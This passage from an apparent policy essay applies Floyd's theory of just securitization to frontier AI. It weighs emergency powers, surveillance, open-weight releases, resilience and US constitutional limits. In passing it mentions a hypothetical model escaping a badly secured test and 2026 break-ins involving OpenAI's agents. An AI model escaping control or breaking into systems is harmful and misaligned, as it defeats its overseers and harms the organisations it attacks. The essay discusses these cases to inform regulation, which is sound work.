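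Floyd also distinguishes threats by their origin. Someone may intend the harm, nobody may have caused it, as with many diseases, or people may cause it unintentionally, either because they don't realise what they are doing or through neglect of a danger they could have foreseen. A terrorist who used Corvane's model would pose an intended threat, while an escape from a badly secured test would probably result from neglect. After the break-ins of 2026, a developer could hardly claim that such an escape was unforeseeable. Floyd notes that people who cause harm by neglect can usually be persuaded to behave differently, which is another reason to try fines and inspections before emergency powers.

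### Who decides that the threat is real

Floyd's theory requires a real threat, and even writers who are worried about AI disagree widely about how great the threat is. Torres cites estimates by Toby Ord, who thinks there is about a one-in-ten chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe within a century, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who puts the chance of annihilation above 95 per cent. LeCun finds the idea ridiculous. Ord's figure is a personal judgement rather than a measured rate, but if the risk were the same every year, it would be about 0.1 per cent a year, ten times the limit that British nuclear regulators set for the risk of death to a member of the public.

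Floyd calls a threat "objective" when the available evidence gives decisive reasons to believe in it. A government that acts on good evidence and turns out to be wrong therefore has an excuse, while one that failed to gather the evidence is to blame. This standard is sensible because governments can't wait for a catastrophe to confirm the forecast before they act.

Rataj objects that Floyd leaves open how much evidence is enough and who should judge it. To decide whether an adversary is a threat, Floyd would look at its capabilities and intentions, partly by comparing what it says with what it does. Rataj replies that a frightened state and an aggressive one may both build up weapons. If Chinese developers doubled the size of their training runs, American officials could not tell from this whether China was planning an attack, feared one or wanted better products to sell. This objection is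 weaker where a model might escape from a careless developer, because officials don't need to know the developer's intentions.

A government can meet Floyd's first criterion much more easily with evidence about one model than with a theory about AI in general. If two independent teams found that Corvane's model could design a virus capable of causing a pandemic, and thieves had stolen the model's weights, officials could act without settling the argument between LeCun and Yudkowsky. Emergency powers should therefore apply to particular systems, based on specific findings. The office that wants to use those powers shouldn't be the only judge of the evidence.

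### Emergencies that outlast the danger

The criminologist Ian Loader doubts that officials would use Floyd's criteria. In Floyd and colleagues' symposium, he argues that applying the criteria takes time and careful comparison, while people who declare an emergency insist that there is no time. Officials may also deny that they are securitizing anything. Floyd answers that securitization is usually a conscious choice and that there is often more time than leaders admit. In Britain in 2020, for example, two weeks passed between Boris Johnson first telling people with coronavirus symptoms to stay at home and the start of the legal lockdown.

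Officials might not have two weeks to deal with a dangerous AI system. But Congress could do much of the moral reasoning in advance by writing the conditions for an order into law, so that an official only has to establish the facts. Loader also fairly criticizes Floyd for paying too little attention to the ordinary institutions that make emergencies less likely. A country with competent inspectors already inside its AI companies would have less need for a president with sweeping powers, and Floyd agrees that building institutions matters.

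Paul Roe, a security scholar, objects that Floyd treats harmful measures, rather than rushed decisions, as what makes securitization exceptional. A legislature may debate for two years and still pass a brutal law. Roe also thinks security policy need not aim to eliminate a threat. A town where bored teenagers commit burglaries might jail them, encourage residents to fit alarms, or open youth centres. Governments could likewise shut dangerous models down, manage them with tests and safeguards, or improve relations with rivals so that nobody feels forced to race.

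Floyd replies that a harsh law is not securitization if nobody has claimed there is a threat to survival. That preserves her definition, but it means her test would not apply to a licensing law that was passed after a calm debate and could still ruin small developers. The proportionality standard would apply to such a law, which is a good reason to use both standards.

Emergency controls on AI may be most likely to go wrong by becoming permanent, as the legal scholar Fiona de Londras says counterterrorism measures have. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council ordered every member state to change its criminal law on the financing of terrorism. Those changes were permanent, and although the UN offices that grew up around them have time-limited mandates, states always renew them. De Londras argues that so many budgets and organisations now depend on counterterrorism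 that nobody could easily undo it, and that a theory about exceptional measures offers little guidance on measures that have become normal.

Floyd largely concedes the point. She focused on the most harmful measures because they are the hardest to justify, and she accepts that permanent security management needs its own ethics, probably with more emphasis on public consent. She thinks undoing the counterterrorism system would be politically difficult but not impossible.

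Expiry dates are not enough to limit government powers over AI if renewal becomes a habit. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would let the commerce secretary keep renewing a final order. A better rule would let the secretary renew it once, then require a judge to approve any further extension based on new evidence. Emergency laws should lapse after two or three years unless the legislature votes to renew them, with an independent report on what they have achieved.

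### Power and surveillance

The objection about state power is strongest against a worldwide regime. Hobson and Corry warn that security measures could become all-pervasive if governments treat distant risks, and not just direct threats, as matters of survival. This warning applies well to AI because any capable model might someday help someone do something terrible.

Hobson and Corry also distrust appeals to humanity. Somebody has to decide what humanity needs, and in practice this may be a "global security elite" from already powerful countries. For example, a chip agreement run by the United States and its allies might, in the name of everyone's safety, keep poorer countries from building their own AI while its founders continued to train the largest models.

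Power would still be concentrated without government monitoring, since a few companies already make decisions that affect everyone. Unlike governments, though, companies can't imprison people. The best safeguard within a country is to divide the powers, so that one body inspects, another applies for orders and a court grants them. An international agency would need to give countries without large AI companies real votes and a share of the benefits of AI as well as the restrictions.

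Surveillance would be a danger even under a well-meaning government. In the introduction to her book, Floyd discusses the documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. They revealed that, after governments had securitized terrorism, American and British intelligence agencies could read millions of emails and live chats. She also recalls Jean Charles de Menezes, an electrician whom London police shot dead in 2005 after wrongly suspecting him of terrorism.

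Monitoring everyone's AI use would cast suspicion on many innocent people, even with a very good detection system. Suppose 500 million people use Corvane's chatbot, 500 of them are planning mass murder, and the system identifies 99 per cent of the plotters while wrongly flagging only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 495 plotters and about 500,000 innocent people, so only about one suspect in a thousand would be guilty. The innocent people would include novelists, worried parents and researchers testing whether the chatbot gives dangerous advice.

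Officials should monitor developers' systems but not users' conversations, unless a judge has approved a search targeting a particular suspect. The law should let researchers probe models for weaknesses without being treated as attackers. It should also let officials use data filed in the register to enforce AI safety rules, but not to enforce immigration law or help a political campaign. The authority could log every search of its records and delete old files, and people could sue it for misusing their data.

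### Large firms and open models

Regulation meant to restrain large AI companies can also protect them from smaller competitors. If compliance costs $2 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.02 per cent of it on compliance, while a company with $50 million spends 4 per cent. Large companies can also afford to help write the technical standards. Exempting small developers would solve part of this problem but would miss a small company with a dangerous model. A fairer solution would be to charge fees in proportion to the computing a developer uses and offer free government testing to small firms whose models need it.

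Developers who publish their models' weights have a stronger complaint. Publishing weights lets outsiders study AI, run it privately and build products without a large company's permission. These developers also can't switch off copies of their models or monitor how people use them, so a law requiring both would in effect ban open models.

But the same fact strengthens the case for checks before release, because Corvane could not withdraw the model if it discovered a danger after publishing the weights. A government has good reason to require a test before such a release when the model may have an exceptionally dangerous ability. It should then ask how much more harm criminals could do with the model than they already can with the internet and existing open models. If the answer is very little, blocking the release would restrict researchers without protecting anyone. Any decision to block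 a release should be open to appeal.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject much of the case for controlling who can build advanced AI. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will transform society gradually, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it. They call policies such as licensing and bans on open models "nonproliferation" and say governments couldn't enforce them for long, because the necessary knowledge is widespread and the cost of building a given model keeps falling.

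Narayanan and Kapoor also think restriction could make the world more fragile, because if everyone relied on a few companies' models, one flaw or theft could affect everyone at once. Safeguards inside a model are limited too, since a model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user will send it to customers or fraud victims. They would therefore strengthen defenses where attacks do damage, for example with better email filters and faster repair of software flaws, an approach they call resilience. This is compatible with a register, since they want governments to collect more evidence about how people use AI and how it fails.

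The events of 2026 partly support them. Hugging Face detected the intruders with its own AI-assisted defences, before OpenAI understood what its agents had done. But in the Medicare case, Services Australia did not find the weakness in its portal during the 12 weeks after the break-in, and confirmed it only after OpenAI's email. Thousands of schools, hospitals and town councils probably have worse defences, and somebody would have to pay to improve them.

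Resilience also works better against some dangers than others. A company can repair a software flaw in hours and restore its files from a backup, but a country facing a new virus may wait months for a vaccine. The argument for restricting access is therefore strongest for models that could help someone start a pandemic, and much weaker for models that write convincing scams. Governments should spend money on resilience in either case, because any licensing system will sometimes fail.

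### What the American constitution allows

In the United States, courts could still strike down a regime that passed both moral tests. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as to silence them. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, the government has more freedom to require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services, as long as the requirement isn't unduly burdensome. Corvane's address and training compute would probably qualify.

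A law that makes AI developers give their opinion of their own systems' dangers might not survive a free speech challenge. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. That year the same court ruled against a requirement that companies assess the risk of children seeing harmful material online, even though they would have given those assessments to the state in confidence. A frontier developer could argue that a compulsory report on "catastrophic risk" likewise forces it to take a position on a disputed question. The state would reply that it is asking about product safety, as it does with medicines and cars. It would have a stronger case if it asked for test results, dates and security measures instead of general predictions.

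Inspections raise a different problem, because the Fourth Amendment protects businesses from unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. A neutral inspection plan can be enough to get the warrant, even if the inspectors don't suspect a crime. The court makes an exception for closely regulated industries, but in 2015 it counted only four, including mining and gun sales. In the same ruling, it struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that let police read hotels' guest registers on demand, because hotels couldn't have a neutral official review the demand first. Congress could avoid this problem by letting Corvane challenge an inspection before it takes place, and by requiring a quick decision so that the company can't use the delay to destroy evidence.

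The Fifth Amendment gives companies some protection for their trade secrets. In a 1984 case about pesticides, the Supreme Court held that the government could require safety data as a condition of registering a product, but might have to pay compensation if it disclosed data it had promised to keep secret. Strict confidentiality would therefore protect an AI register from compensation claims as well as protecting companies' trade secrets.

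Court challenges to licences for publishing model weights would be the hardest to predict. Some courts have treated source code as protected speech, but the law appears unsettled for weights, which people can't read as they read code. A developer could argue that the licence requirement is an unconstitutional restraint on publication. A rule that covered only models with proven dangerous abilities, set a short deadline for licensing decisions and gave developers immediate access to a judge would have a better chance of surviving than a general ban on unlicensed release.

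Challenges to AI disclosure laws have already begun. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to identify those that might compel disclosures in breach of the First Amendment. The same month, Elon Musk's company xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argued that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets. A federal judge declined to suspend the law in March 2026. That law concerns training data, not catastrophic risks, and no court appears to have decided whether the frontier AI laws in California or New York violate the First Amendment.
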